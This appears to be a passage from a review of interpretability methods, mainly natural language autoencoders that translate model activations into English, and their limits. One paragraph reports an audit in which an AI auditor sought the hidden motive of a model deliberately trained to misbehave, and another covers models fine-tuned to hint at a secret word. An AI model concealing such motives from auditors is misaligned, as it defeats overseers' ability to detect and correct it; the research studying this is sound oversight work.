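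Harada and Hamada conclude that controlling a representation is easier than controlling behaviour, but their two tests were not equally hard. In the probe test, they changed neurons at the layer where the probe was most accurate, so the change probably reached the probe almost directly. A written label depends on every later layer as well. They also selected neurons by what activates them, which the "John" neuron shows can be a poor guide to what a neuron adds.

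The selected groups are also very large. A layer of this model has 14,336 neurons, so 30 per cent is about 4,300. With only 12 statements per trait, those statements will rank highly for many neurons by chance.

These neurons help the model recognise a description of a trait, which is different from having the trait. A model can correctly match "is outgoing, sociable" to extraversion and still answer the questionnaire like an introvert. To connect neurons with a model's questionnaire scores, researchers would have to show that the same neurons change how strongly the model agrees with such statements about itself.

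### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of directions with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two copies of the model they were studying. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the hidden state from this text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

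The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

They first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. This gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

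They also ran five tests where they could predict what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Training made the descriptions more informative on all five, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Many claims in the descriptions were false, and training didn't improve this. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens.

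In one audit, researchers used the method to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user was a non-native speaker, so the researchers looked for training examples that could have taught it this. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

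The training data provided evidence that didn't depend on the descriptions. This was needed because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cats" whenever a gamble looked attractive, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cats" into the right hidden state. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstruction, so the exact wording is unlikely to contain a hidden code. However, a consistently wrong label could still produce a good reconstruction after translation.

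Editing a description can test whether it is connected with behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation with the choice, but point out that the activation could represent the instructions rather than a belief about them.

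### Do the descriptions tell us anything the prompt doesn't?

A description of an activation may only repeat what is in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* on two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes. Both insert a target model's activations into a second model, which then answers questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared these methods with a model that received the original text and no activations. On six sets of questions, the text-only model answered 64 per cent correctly for Llama 3, compared with 64 per cent for LIT and 38 per cent for Patchscopes. For Ministral, the figures were 68, 61 and 27 per cent.

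Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most questions, a model that read only this reconstructed text did about as well as LIT. In another experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, and the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge.

These experiments didn't test natural language autoencoders, but the first criticism applies to the five tests above. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all of them. It is reasonable to use the tests to compare autoencoders with each other, as they do, but the scores don't show that the activations revealed anything new.

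The second criticism applies to an audit reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent with other tools, including sparse features. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so the motive in its descriptions may have come from its own training rather than from the activations it was describing. This doesn't matter much to an auditor, who only needs the right answer, but it weakens the claim that the motive was present in a particular activation.

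*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by applying verbalizers trained on the original models to versions fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The verbalizers had never been trained on the secret, so they must have got it from the activations.

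In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of 32 wordings of the question. A stronger model could infer much more from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. Qwen's activations seem to contain inferences that it doesn't report when asked, although the verbalizer may have made some of them itself.

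For behaviour, it matters more whether a description identifies the cause of an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, then checked whether the descriptions could be used to tell. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, although reconstruction kept improving, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped.

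*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar limit in predicting which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictions based on natural language autoencoders and two other activation-based tools were no better than those based on the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour.

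### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on what researchers already know about the behaviour.

| Unit | What it can show about a choice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether one number predicts the choice and can change it | What produces that number, and whether the model needs it |
| Neuron | Which parts of the network add to that number, and when | How many other neurons and attention heads contribute |
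| Sparse feature | A possible cause that nobody had thought to label | Whether its name is right, and whether later layers use it |
| Verbal description | What the model may be keeping track of at a given token | Whether the description is true, and whether it explains the choice |

A fitted utility or a height on a map gives one number per option, so a direction is the obvious first unit to try. Neurons can then help explain where the direction's score comes from. Sparse features are more useful when researchers have no score to fit, but steering with them has had mixed results. It had no effect on the missed medical hazards and little effect in the slot-machine study, but steering with a single feature chosen for its meaning did change Llama's gambles. Verbal descriptions are most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, as with the replies in Russian.

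Researchers can also pair a direction with text that is easier to check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. Running the original model on a passage shows whether the passage strongly activates that direction. With the preference vector, this method might produce tasks that score higher than all 6,000 in the study. If Gemma didn't choose those tasks over its previous favourites, the vector would be measuring something other than preference.
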